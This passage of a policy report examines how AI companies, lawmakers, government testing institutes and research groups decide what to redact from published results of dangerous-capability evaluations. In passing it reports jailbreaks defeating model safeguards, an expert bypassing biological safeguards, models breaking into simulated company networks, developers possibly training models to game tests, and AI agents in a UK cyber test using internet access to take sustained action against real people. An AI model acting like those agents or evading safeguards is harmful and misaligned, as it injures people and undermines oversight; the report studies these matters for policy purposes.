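| Meta, Frontier AI Framework (February 2025) | It plans to keep sharing information about development and testing, through model cards and research papers | No list of grounds | Not stated |
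| xAI, Risk Management Framework (August 2025) | It "may" publish benchmark results, reviews of its own compliance and some other information | Information whose release would threaten public safety, national security or its intellectual property | Not stated |

California law now requires large developers to review their frameworks every year, so the current wording may differ from these 2025 texts.

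OpenAI's promise was the firmest of the four. It listed the kinds of information readers could expect and committed OpenAI to disclosing more about safeguards when a result was more dangerous. The Frontier Model Forum's approach is roughly the reverse, because it treats a dangerous result as a reason to say less, but the two are compatible because OpenAI could still redact what it disclosed. However, the promise applied only to "major" deployments, and OpenAI decides which deployments are major.

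xAI gave the clearest list of grounds but barely promised to publish anything. A company that only says it "may" publish a result has little need of a redaction rule, since it can leave the whole result out. Google DeepMind's text was mostly about telling governments, which could serve safety well in an emergency but leaves the public dependent on the company's habits.

All four frameworks described a process for deciding whether a model was safe enough to release. At OpenAI, for instance, an internal Safety Advisory Group made recommendations and the chief executive or a delegate made the final decision. None of the frameworks set out a procedure for deciding which passages to remove from the published account. Anthropic's policy is better mainly because it promises to disclose redactions and makes named officers responsible for the underlying report.

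### California: a redaction needs a reason

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main publication duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

With each new frontier model, these large developers must publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and the other steps taken under the safety framework. The law allows redactions only where they are "necessary" to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. A developer that redacts something must describe the character of the redaction and the justification for it, as far as the concern behind the redaction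 allows, and must keep the unredacted information for five years.

This is stricter than Anthropic's policy. It allows redactions only on the listed grounds and only when they are necessary, and it requires a reason for them, which Anthropic only aims to give. The two lists of grounds also differ.

| Reason for redacting | Anthropic's policy | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Danger to the public | Yes | Yes, if necessary |
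| Trade secrets | Yes | Yes, for the developer's own |
| Other confidential business information | Yes | Not listed |
| The developer's cybersecurity | Not listed separately, but the list is open | Yes |
| National security | Yes, where legal restrictions apply | Yes |
| A contract with another company | Yes | Not listed |
| Personal privacy | Yes | Only where another law requires it |

AI companies often license material from others, and Martinez (2025) points out that the agreements usually forbid disclosure, so a developer may have to reconcile a confidentiality agreement with a legal duty to be transparent. SB 53 protects "the frontier developer's trade secrets", which on a plain reading excludes a supplier's. Martinez also notes that the right to redact applies only to published documents.

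This conflict should be rare in test results, because the law requires so little detail that a summary can comply without including any test questions, prompts or transcripts. The main weakness in the redaction rule is that developers can seemingly avoid explaining omissions by writing a thin summary from the start, because the duty to explain applies when a developer "redacts information in a document". A careful company that writes a detailed report and blacks out three lines must explain each redaction.

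The law limits how much a summary can leave out. A developer must not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A company might break this rule by reporting an accurate but low score without saying that the model had refused to answer many of the questions. It would have a defence if it honestly and reasonably thought the refusals were unimportant.

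SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risk from information that a model outputs if substantially similar information is publicly accessible from a source other than a foundation model, the law's term for a general-purpose AI model. The redaction clause has no such exclusion, but a developer would still struggle to argue that public safety makes it "necessary" to redact something anyone can read in a textbook. It could make a better argument if the danger came from collecting scattered facts in one place.

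No regulator has to approve a redaction beforehand, and the redaction clause does not require developers to send anyone the unredacted text. Under the five-year rule, however, the original should still exist if an investigator asks for it. The state's Attorney General can enforce the law through civil penalties. Amendments to the bill cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. For the smallest company in the large-developer category, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue.

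Under the same amendments, developers no longer have to publish risk assessments for models that they use only internally. They send summaries to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule. The office must restrict access to staff who need the information, and the state's public records law does not apply to these summaries. As companies keep more of their strongest models for internal use, this exemption could keep more information from the public than redactions do.

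California's redaction rule may not cover every document Anthropic publishes about risk. Anthropic says on its transparency pages that it complies with SB 53 through a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, and that its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. The redaction clause applies to documents that a developer publishes to comply with the law. It therefore covers the compliance framework, and also the system card if Anthropic uses the card for its required summaries. It may not cover a Risk Report, which is where Anthropic gives its fullest account of risk. The law could therefore require Anthropic to explain a redaction in the system card, while only the company's own policy covers a similar one in the Risk Report.

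### New York: not in force until January

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, is not yet in effect. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature to amend it, and signed the amendments on March 27, 2026. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, which is also the deadline for large developers to register with the state, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The registration portal opened in November.

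The bill New York's legislature first passed in 2025 listed its own "appropriate redactions" for safety protocols, including those for employee and customer privacy. Later changes responded to the governor's complaint that the bill imposed broad obligations without being specific enough, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The changes moved the law much closer to California's SB 53, which is therefore probably a better guide than the original bill to how New York will treat redactions.

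The two states' laws may not stay aligned. The law firm Wiley, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), calls some of New York's provisions a marked departure from California's. One important difference is that a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can write rules under the Act, and it could use that power to specify what a developer must say about a redaction. California's statute does not specify this. Penalties are also higher for repeat offenders, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). The same article reports that a similar Illinois law, SB 315, starts in 2027.

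### The European Union: one report for the regulator, another for the public

The European Union handles hazardous detail mostly by having companies give it to a regulator. The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, applies to the most capable models. A company that signs it agrees to give a full Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, by the time it puts a model on the market. The company may redact the report only where national security law requires it, not to protect trade secrets or public safety.

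The public gets much less. Signatories agree to publish a summary of the report, with high-level descriptions of the risk assessment results and safeguards, to the extent necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks (the EU's term for large-scale risks from the most capable models). They can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would undermine their safety or security measures. Unlike SB 53, the code does not require them to describe or justify each removal to readers.

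European readers may therefore know less about an omission than Californian readers, even though European regulators know far more. This seems a reasonable tradeoff if the AI Office has enough biologists and security experts to read the full, confidential reports critically. If it doesn't, nobody will have checked those reports properly.

The code is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act has imposed binding duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026. Signing the code is one way to show compliance, and companies that don't sign must show it by other means. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, the one that covers these reports, and Meta refused to sign.

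### One sentence under three sets of rules

Suppose that a company's internal draft contains this invented sentence:

> The model diagnosed 31 of 40 failed virus cultures in problems that Halden Biolabs wrote for us, and it was most reliable at stage three.

Before publication, the company wants to cut the last clause, because an attacker would learn from it where the model is most useful. It also wants to cut the name of Halden Biolabs, because its contract with the firm forbids disclosure.

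| Rules | "It was most reliable at stage three" | "Halden Biolabs" |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, in a Risk Report | The company may redact it for public safety. It must disclose the redaction and should aim to give a brief reason. At least 200 employees see the original. | The company may redact it because of the contract, with the same disclosure. |
| SB 53, in a system card | The company may redact it if that is necessary for public safety. It must describe what it removed, for example "the stage at which the model performed best", give the reason, and keep the original for five years. | The contract alone is not a listed ground. The company would have to show that the name is its own trade secret, or find another ground. |
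| EU code | The AI Office sees the clause. The company can leave it out of the public summary if printing it would undermine safety measures. | The AI Office sees the name. The company can leave it out of the public summary as sensitive commercial information. |

All three sets of rules would probably allow the company to remove the first detail, with fairly good reason. "Stage three" is vague in this sentence, but a specialist might work out its meaning from the rest of the report. The reader gets the most useful explanation under California's rules, because "the stage at which the model performed best" shows that the model's ability was uneven but not where it was strongest. Under Anthropic's policy, the reader might see only a black bar and the words "public safety".

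Publishing the supplier's name is harmless by comparison but causes more legal difficulty. Readers might want the name so they can check whether Halden Biolabs has a good record or also sells services to the company. The contract might allow a label such as "a commercial laboratory", which would give readers some of that information.

The company could also avoid most of these rules by rewriting the sentence before anyone calls it a redaction:

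> The model diagnosed 31 of 40 failed virus cultures.

This version is true and looks complete. Anthropic's policy would not require a notice, because the report would contain no redactions. SB 53 probably wouldn't either, as long as this version doesn't mislead, because the law requires a summary and this is one. Under the EU code, the AI Office would still see both missing details only if the company had kept them in the full Model Report.

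## What do government institutes publish from their tests?

Government testers write their own questions and keep their own results, so they don't have to rely on a company's draft report, but they still have to decide how much to publish. The UK's AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, announced its policy in February 2024. It keeps the details of its methods confidential "to prevent the risk of manipulation if revealed" and aims to publish "a select portion" of its results, with restrictions on proprietary, sensitive and national security information (AI Safety Institute, 2024).

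The institute did not define "sensitive" or name whoever makes the selection. Nor did it promise to tell readers when something is missing.

### Gaming a test and misusing it

The worry about manipulation is mainly that a developer who had the questions could train its model to fail or refuse them while leaving the underlying ability intact. That could happen with a test on any subject, whereas misuse by attackers is a concern only for tests on dangerous subjects.

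The institute's only stated reason for keeping its methods secret was to prevent gaming, but the same document suggests that hazard mattered too. It describes a test of biased career advice in enough detail for a reader to imitate it. The institute invented teenagers with various interests and hobbies, varied their sex and their parents' jobs, and asked a model to recommend a career. For a teenager who liked French and history, the model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time when the parents were affluent and 13% of the time when they were less affluent.

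The institute disclosed much less about biology. It reported that models' accuracy on 101 microbiology questions had risen from about 5% to 60% in two years, but it gave no sample question and didn't name the models. A developer could game the career test as easily as the biology test, so fear of gaming alone can't explain the difference. The institute may also have cared less about protecting the career test, which it had built as a demonstration.

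The AI Security Institute keeps some information secret from the companies whose models it tests. Questions sent to a hosted model pass through the developer's servers, so evaluators may need a guarantee that the company won't log them, according to the institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. To restrict information among its own staff, the institute also divides them into groups with different access and uses code names for each main AI company and each test of an unreleased model.

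Before it starts work on the model, the institute drafts and approves its report, including the kinds of headline claims it expects to make. This should make it harder to change the format when a result is alarming. But the draft is internal, so outsiders can't compare it with the published version.

### From colour names to named models

In May 2024 the institute published headline results for several publicly available models, which it identified only by colour names, without explaining why. The tests covered cyber attacks, chemistry and biology, safeguards, and autonomous systems. The institute announced the results in its *Fourth progress report* (2024), where it disclosed that even basic jailbreaks could defeat the models' safeguards.

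One possible reason to withhold the models' names was that identifying the one with the weakest safeguards would tell attackers which to use. But if basic jailbreaks worked on all of them, attackers would have gained little from the names. Leaving out the names also made the results much less useful to other readers, who couldn't compare them with the developers' own reports.

By the end of 2024 the institute was naming the models it tested. It published joint reports with its American counterpart on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and on OpenAI's o1, with results for each domain. In *Our First Year*, published on the institute's first anniversary, its director, Ilott, and chief technology officer, Leung, explained that they couldn't release all their results because these "often contain sensitive material". That could mean a dangerous protocol, a company's trade secret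 or an official secret, and readers can't tell which.

The AI Security Institute gave a clearer reason for withholding details in December 2025, when it left the specifics of high-risk tasks out of its *Frontier AI Trends Report* "to prevent misuse". The report draws on two years of tests of more than 30 systems. Until then, the institute had mainly shared its results within government and with AI companies, according to *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. It decided to publish because it thought the public needed evidence about the pace of AI development.

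Most of the results in the Trends Report are aggregated, and the institute warns against using them to compare particular models or developers. The report describes the tests in more detail. The biology and chemistry sets each contain more than 280 open-ended questions, and human experts averaged 38% on the biology set and 48% on the chemistry set. In another study, non-experts using AI had 4.7 times the odds (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9) of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people using only the internet. The report does not include the protocols.

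The report compares how long an expert took to get past the biological safeguards of two unnamed models released six months apart. The expert needed 10 minutes for one, using a publicly known method, and more than seven hours for the other. There was a better reason to withhold names here than in 2024, because naming the first model could have led attackers to it.

In 2026 the AI Security Institute named the models behind some of its cyber results. It reported in April that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The institute said OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then became the second model to finish one of its multi-step attack simulations.

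The latest example is the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1. Zero Energy is a simulated company network with stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models broke into it in every completed run, while OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The institute also released a technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The institute said it had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what an ordinary user could do.

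This is much more specific than the Frontier Model Forum's guidance requires for a model that has crossed a danger threshold. It still seems reasonable, because knowing that a model can break into a network doesn't teach anyone how to do it, and defenders urgently need the warning.

The institute doesn't always publish its findings promptly. In the Trends Report, it estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling roughly every eight months, or possibly faster. By February 2026 its internal estimate was 4.7 months, but it didn't publish that figure until May, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Doubling every eight months means 2.8-fold growth in a year, while doubling every 4.7 months means almost sixfold growth. Neither figure would help an attacker, so ordinary checking and drafting probably caused the delay.

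### What the American centre publishes

The UK institute's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISSI, long abbreviated CAISI), also publishes results for named models. It is part of NIST, the US standards agency. In September 2025 it compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones on 19 benchmarks, some public and some private. For the private benchmarks, it published the scores but not the questions. The centre could be fairly open about DeepSeek because anyone can download the company's models, so it needed no confidential access.

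Some of the centre's work is meant for other agencies. In October 2026 the company Scale published DualChem, a benchmark to help government agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry. It was the first benchmark from Scale's partnership with the centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

NIST has a separate programme where the only argument for secrecy is that it prevents gaming of the tests. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the programme, launched in July 2026, grades models in selected areas using data that only NIST holds.

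NIST is also drafting guidance for other evaluators. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on a draft, AI 800-2, until March 31, 2026. Its voluntary practices cover three stages of an evaluation, ending with analysing and reporting the results, according to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). In November NIST released another draft, on measuring how much AI helps people do a task, which is open for comment until February 22, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

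An earlier NIST draft, AI 800-1, recommended that developers disclose detailed information about their models' safeguards. In 2024 SIIA, a software industry association, asked NIST to reconsider the recommendation from an attacker's point of view. The objection was fair, since a precise description of a filter can help someone evade it, but it also suited an industry that would rather disclose less.

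The public knows very little about classified testing. In 2025, the Commerce Department put the centre in charge of unclassified evaluations, which left classified work largely to other agencies. Anthropic said in its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 that it works with the National Nuclear Security Administration on nuclear risk evaluations but does not publish the results.

Governments may keep even their testing framework secret. The White House finalized a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not released it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Parts of such a document might be sensitive, but it is harder to see how an attacker or a developer could exploit a basic description of who tests which models and when.

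### What institutes share with one another

Institutes can also share findings with other governments without publishing them. Ten members, including the UK, the US, Japan, Kenya and the European Union, belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which was founded in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes.

Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, proposed a way for the two leading institutes to decide what to share with the others in their network. For any information worth sharing, they would ask whether it might be proprietary, and whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or harm national security. If both answers are no, they would share it. If either is a clear yes, they would withhold it from the network for now, though they might still give it to a trusted ally. They would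 decide the remaining cases individually.

| Decision | Information |
|---|---|
| Share by default | Lessons about running an institute; standards for evaluation and risk management; testing software; definitions of AI incidents |
| Decide case by case | Early research; risk estimates and forecasts; detailed evaluation methods; test results for models already released |
| Withhold from the network | Test results for unreleased models; access to those models; model weights and other company secrets; detailed reports of cyber incidents at AI companies |

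A test result can move from the bottom row to the middle row when the company releases the model, because the result is then less commercially sensitive. Detailed methods are in the middle row because sharing them would let more institutes run the tests, but a leak could help someone draw out the dangerous abilities being tested.

Thurnherr acknowledges that the categories are too broad and that some results are far more sensitive than others. A more basic gap is that neither question covers gaming. A set of harmless, government-owned questions would pass both, even though each additional recipient makes a developer more likely to see them. Thurnherr does discuss another risk of sharing too freely. If every institute adopts the same methods, they may all make the same mistakes.

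Canada's industry department, ISED, covers both gaming and misuse in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post for the network. ISED wants evaluators to be as open as possible by default, whereas the Frontier Model Forum tells them to choose the narrower audience when in doubt. ISED lists three kinds of material to withhold: datasets with dangerous content, findings about how to attack a model, and test sets that could end up in training data.

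It recommends a different remedy for each problem. If a dataset is dangerous, evaluators should describe how they built and checked it, perhaps with invented examples, and give the contents only to vetted people who need them. If the worry is that test questions will end up in training data, evaluators can publish some and hold back the rest. They would have to hold back a large share, since a developer could use the published questions to generate similar ones for training.

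The network itself gives less guidance on what to leave out. Its *Best Practice* (2026) for automated tests recommends keeping questions or answers private to prevent contamination, but does not cover red-teaming or uplift studies, two of the most sensitive kinds of test.

### Why trust a test nobody can inspect?

ISED also makes the main argument against secret methods, that nobody can trust or compare results without clear reporting. For instance, outsiders can't spot faulty grading or weak elicitation. The UK institute's testers spent two weeks improving elicitation for one model by refining its tools and instructions, which raised its score on a set of cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points.

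Ilott and Leung describe the institute's mission as giving governments an empirical understanding of AI safety, and stress that its tests are not safety certificates. Officials can receive details that the public can't and use them to decide whether to intervene. They could also vouch publicly for evidence they have seen.

This is a good reason not to publish a hazardous task. It is a weaker reason for hiding methods in general, because the institute also claims a public role. *Early lessons* argues that independent tests support public confidence by verifying companies' claims about their models. The tests can't support that confidence very well if the public has to take them on trust too. Secrecy is also a problem for ministers, who are unlikely to find a mistake in the grading themselves. It helps that the institute gets feedback from its research directors and outside advisers before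 testing begins, but the institute chooses those advisers.

The institute also has a reason to withhold details that is unrelated to hazard. Thurnherr warns that companies may stop cooperating if an institute shares their information too widely. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* (Kelly, 2026) covered reports that the institute would not get to test the two companies' new models. The December results show that it did test recent OpenAI models with their safeguards off, which normally requires the developer's help. An institute that depends on companies' cooperation might hesitate to publish something that embarrasses one of them, and the word "sensitive" is vague enough to cover the omission.

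The institute has been more open about its own failures. In August it reported that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had used their internet access to take sustained action against real people. It paused its riskiest cyber tests, then explained in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) how it had tightened internet access and begun monitoring tests as they ran. Publishing these details of its methods gave away no test questions or attack techniques. If the institute had disclosed the internet access beforehand, someone outside might have questioned it.

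## How do academic and nonprofit evaluators review their own work for hazards?

In August 2023 ARC Evals, the nonprofit that later became METR, published tests of AI agents and left out some material, even though it thought publishing that material would probably do more good than harm. The agents were versions of GPT-4 and Claude with scaffolding that let them work through tasks on their own. One task was a targeted phishing attack in which the testers played the victim.

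ARC Evals explained its omissions in a statement, *Potential risks of publication and our response*. It had removed the complete transcripts of its agents' runs and its more detailed accounts of their strengths and weaknesses, and it said these were not its only omissions. Paul Christiano, who argued for fuller publication in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, noted that details of the agents' design were also missing.

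ARC Evals was mainly worried about speeding up the development of capable agents. Other developers could learn from transcripts how the scaffolding steers the model, and could use a list of weaknesses to decide what to fix. The group had a real example in Auto-GPT, an early agent program whose creator, Toran Bruce Richards, said he was inspired by a description of ARC Evals' tests in the GPT-4 system card. ARC Evals thought someone would soon have built a similar program anyway. The example also does little to justify the redactions, because Richards needed only a short public description, and the 2023 report still contained plenty of description.

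ARC Evals' best guess was that publishing more would reduce risk overall, and that a majority of the relevant stakeholders would have approved. But its staff disagreed among themselves, and some of the people who reviewed a draft for risks had "significant concerns". The group therefore chose caution "for the time being", citing the lack of consensus and public debate and the early stage of its own analysis. It did not name the reviewers or say how many objected.

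Researchers working on safety evaluations could ask for more access, and ARC Evals planned to share some of the material with AI companies and policymakers. It might publish the rest if the risk became clearly minimal or further analysis justified doing so, but it set no date for deciding.

The omissions made the results harder to check. ARC Evals, which had no model to sell, concluded that its agents were too weak to evade human supervision, but without the transcripts outsiders couldn't judge how well it had drawn out the agents' abilities.

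### Does one objection justify silence?

ARC Evals wrote that fuller publication would probably not have been "unduly unilateralist". The phrase refers to the unilateralist's curse, a problem that Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described in a 2016 paper. It arises when any member of a group can take a step that affects everyone, even if the others disagree. If they all follow their own judgment, the most optimistic person effectively decides for the group, and that person may be mistaken.

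Suppose five laboratories discover the same way of getting dangerous answers out of a model. Publishing it would do more harm than good, but each laboratory has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding the opposite. If they decide separately, the chance that at least one publishes is 41% (1 − 0.9^5). If they follow a majority vote, at least three must make the mistake, and the chance falls below 1%. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommended a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should give weight to the group's view instead of acting only on their own estimate.

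This principle does not mean a group should defer to its most cautious member. Suppose publication would do more good than harm, and each of five reviewers independently has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking otherwise. If any one reviewer can block publication, the group will wrongly withhold the work 41% of the time. Like the unilateralist's curse, a veto lets one person's misjudgment decide the outcome, but with a veto that person is the most pessimistic member of the group.

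With the same numbers, if publishing and withholding looked equally good before the review, and four reviewers then approve while one objects, the odds are 729 to 1 that publishing is better ((0.9 / 0.1)^3). Letting one reviewer veto publication would make sense only if a wrongful release did more than 729 times as much damage as a wrongful omission. That might be true of a protocol for a pandemic virus, but it is hard to believe of transcripts from agents that couldn't evade their supervisors.

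Real reviewers are less independent than this. If the four who approve all rely on the same mistaken assumption, their approvals may count as no more than one vote, which would make the odds even again. The objector may also know something the others don't. For example, a virologist might recognize that a harmless-looking sentence supplies a missing step, and the group should then examine that reason instead of counting votes. ARC Evals did not publish the objectors' reasons, so readers can't judge whether they deserved this weight.

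The curse is also a poor fit for this case because only ARC Evals held its transcripts, so no bolder group could have released them. It applies better to discoveries that several groups can make independently, such as a way of prompting a model.

Christiano accepted that small groups shouldn't act alone against the consensus about a risk. But he believed that most AI safety researchers supported sharing this kind of information, and said he would become more sceptical of sharing it if a majority turned out to be opposed. ARC Evals also thought the majority supported publication, though it admitted it could have checked this more carefully. If both were right, the principle of conformity favoured publishing.

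A better argument for ARC Evals' decision is that publication is irreversible. This justifies a pause to find out what other people think, but the argument weakens the longer the pause lasts. Christiano warned that there was "no default 'safe' option", because keeping the public ignorant of what AI can do might itself be catastrophic.

Christiano also disputed the size of the hazard. He thought agents were a relatively safe way to build powerful AI, since they work in steps that people can follow. He guessed that speeding up AI progress by a day through better agents would later slow it by about half a day, because developers would already have made the easy improvements. Some of the reviewers presumably disagreed, but ARC Evals did not publish a comparable argument for their view.

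### How experts filtered a public question set

Biology evaluators have to worry more about readers who want instructions for causing harm. In *The WMDP Benchmark* (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid this problem by asking about knowledge close to the dangerous material. The benchmark's first version had 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity.

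The team published the questions because private tests prevent most researchers from studying how to make models safer. Each question covers a precursor, neighbour or component of hazardous knowledge. The team aimed for material between general virology, which is too harmless to be useful, and instructions for a weapon, which are too dangerous. It also left out some subjects, including further details of how someone might release a pandemic pathogen.

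Experts then screened the finished questions in three steps:

1. Experts in each field flagged questions that they considered sensitive according to "their own risk models", and the team immediately removed them.
2. Two more experts checked each biology and chemistry question for sensitive information. Cyber questions skipped this step, because the people consulted were mostly worried about the other two fields.
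3. Outside lawyers helped the team to check that publication complied with US export controls.

The first step gives every expert a veto, which is more reasonable here than it was for ARC Evals because removing one question from thousands hardly affects the test, even if the objection was mistaken. But two experts with different risk models could treat the same question differently. Li and colleagues describe the procedure without giving a shared definition of "sensitive" or explaining what happened when the two experts in the second step disagreed.

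The team removed 122 sensitive biology questions and tested how much the omission mattered by comparing two open models' accuracy on the removed questions and the public ones. It did this before and after unlearning, a procedure intended to erase hazardous knowledge from a model. Accuracy was similar on both sets each time, so the public questions seem to be a fair substitute for the removed ones. Few evaluators have measured the effect of an omission this directly. However, the team tested only two models, and both sets test knowledge rather than the ability to carry out a plan.

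WMDP's developers kept dangerous procedures out of the test, which made it safe to publish but less informative about the worst risks. Companies that use the questions face the same limit. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a run on all 408 of WMDP's chemistry questions but warns that higher accuracy does not by itself demonstrate an ability to make chemical weapons.

### A virology test that stays private

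SecureBio, some of whose staff worked on WMDP, restricted access to its Virology Capabilities Test. The test asks about practical problems in laboratory work, some of which involve images. According to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts in early 2025 on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

In an FAQ that appears to concern this test, SecureBio originally told question writers that the test would not be open access. It said it might publish nothing, publish part of the test, or grant access on conditions. It also promised to make the results available to any organization with a record of handling such datasets responsibly.

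According to the FAQ, questions were supposed to be hard for even a trained biologist from another field to answer after a fairly serious literature search. This makes the test difficult, but it also makes the answers more hazardous to publish, because they add more to what readers could find themselves.

The FAQ's discussion of possible harm is mostly about models gaming the test. SecureBio worried that a model might learn from the test, so it designed the test to limit any model's access to the full set of questions. SecureBio also mentioned the "potentially sensitive nature of biological methods".

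SecureBio has since published a more general rule for its assessments of AI models. It decides which material is too hazardous to publish by checking whether the material appears in a list called the BioTIER refusal set "and/or" by consulting people from academia, civil society and governments. The list could make decisions more consistent, and outsiders could catch hazards that it misses. But "and/or" lets SecureBio rely on the list or the consultation alone, and the rule doesn't specify who is consulted or who makes the final decision.

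SecureBio promises to tell readers whether its redactions materially affect the conclusions. Developers can ask it to remove confidential business information, but they can't have a result removed because it is unfavourable.

Other precautions protect the test itself. SecureBio shares some of its tasks with nobody and compares models' scores on those with their scores on the rest. A large gap would suggest that the shared tasks had leaked. SecureBio gives developers summary scores but not the answers to its private tasks, so they can't train a model to pass particular ones.

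### A laboratory trial with ten advisers

A model that does well on virology questions may still be of little use to a beginner in a laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this with 153 novices over eight weeks in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly gave about half of them access to the internet and to AI models without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. The others had only the internet.

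The novices attempted five tasks that together modelled building a virus from its genetic sequence. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet group, a difference that chance could easily explain. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant among all the participants.

Hong and colleagues dealt with much of the hazard before anyone entered the laboratory. They chose a virus that doesn't cause disease and materials that were largely unrelated from one task to the next, so participants never practised a complete dangerous procedure. These choices let the researchers publish many details of the tasks, including the cells they used and the exact thresholds for success.

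An advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security assessed the risks of publishing and authorized publication. The paper names ten members of the board. This review was firmer than the one ARC Evals reported, because readers know who the reviewers were and that publication needed their approval. The paper doesn't say what standard the board applied, whether it voted, or whether it asked for anything to be removed.

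The board was not fully independent. It had advised on the study's design, so it was partly judging its own work, and two of the trial's funders each had a representative on it. One of those funders was the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include the companies that made the models. The main result was reassuring for those companies, so the Forum had a reason to want it published. The two representatives couldn't have decided a majority vote by themselves on a board of ten, but readers don't know whether the board decided by majority.

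The researchers released the trial's statistical plan, an appendix to its preregistration, the analysis code and the program that assigned people to groups. They also collected chat logs, search histories and laboratory notebooks, but the paper's statements on data and code list none of these as available and give no reason. The logs might contain hazardous advice or personal information, or the researchers might not have prepared them for release.

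The logs matter because Hong and colleagues suspect that novices could have gotten more help from the models than they did. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded an image for a model to examine. Other researchers could use the logs to check whether better questions would have produced better help, which would affect how reassuring the result is.

Several of these projects have people in common. Lennart Justen co-authored the WMDP paper, and Jasper Götting was first author of the Virology Capabilities Test paper. Both sat on the three-person committee that decided which participants had followed the trial's protocol well enough to count in one of its analyses. Such overlap is probably unavoidable in a small field, but it means that several reviewers may add less independent judgment than the same number of unconnected reviewers would.

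### A committee and a public log

None of these evaluators published enough for an outsider to reconstruct how they weighed an objection. In July 2026, Navaie proposed a procedure that would leave a better record. It is part of a code of conduct for AI safety research and begins with a scale of four disclosure levels.

| Level | What the researchers release |
|---|---|
| L0: Public | Code, data where the law allows, the evaluation method, overall results and a summary of the uncertainties |
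| L1: Public with redactions | The same material, with hazardous prompts, model weights or details of attacks removed, and the reason recorded |
| L2: Controlled access | Sensitive material, only to vetted outsiders who accept conditions |
| L3: Delayed release | The fact that something is missing and the reason now, and the material itself once the risk has fallen or defences exist |

Different parts of one study can be at different levels. Unlike the Frontier Model Forum's tiers, the ladder has no level for material that should be permanently restricted to the few people who need it. Material that remains hazardous would therefore have to stay at L2 or be held indefinitely at L3.

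To use any level above L0, the researchers convene a committee of at least three members: the lead researcher, a safety reviewer who did not work on the study, and an outside expert. Together they complete and sign the five-part form that Navaie requires for every restriction.

They keep the hazardous material private and then publish a log entry that lists the level, the kinds of material withheld, the date for reconsidering the decision, and the members who signed.

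Anyone can appeal a restriction through a public channel. They can argue that it is too broad or poorly supported, that the committee wasn't independent enough, or that the restriction has stayed in place past its review date. A new committee decides the appeal, and at least half its members must have had no part in the original decision.

### The form, filled in for bread

Suppose a university group runs the invented bread test, in a world where baking good bread is dangerous knowledge. The group wants to withhold all 60 transcripts because in 12 of them the model gives a working method for rescuing a gummy loaf. The committee consists of the lead researcher, a safety researcher from another department and a professional baker. They fill in the form as follows.

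| Part of the form | The committee's answer |
|---|---|
| Who could misuse the material, how, and at what scale? | Any beginner with an oven could follow a transcript. Many people could do it, but each would rescue only one loaf at a time. |
| How plausible is the misuse, and how much harm would it do? | It is likely, though each loaf does little harm. In a private trial, 14 of 20 beginners rescued a loaf with the transcripts, compared with 4 of 20 who used a cookbook. |
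| Would a milder measure reduce the risk? | Yes. With the oven temperatures and times blacked out, 4 of another 20 beginners succeeded, the same as with the cookbook. The other 48 transcripts contain no working method. |
| What level of disclosure applies? | L0 for the 48 harmless transcripts and L1 for the 12 redacted ones. Vetted researchers can see the full text of the 12 at L2. |
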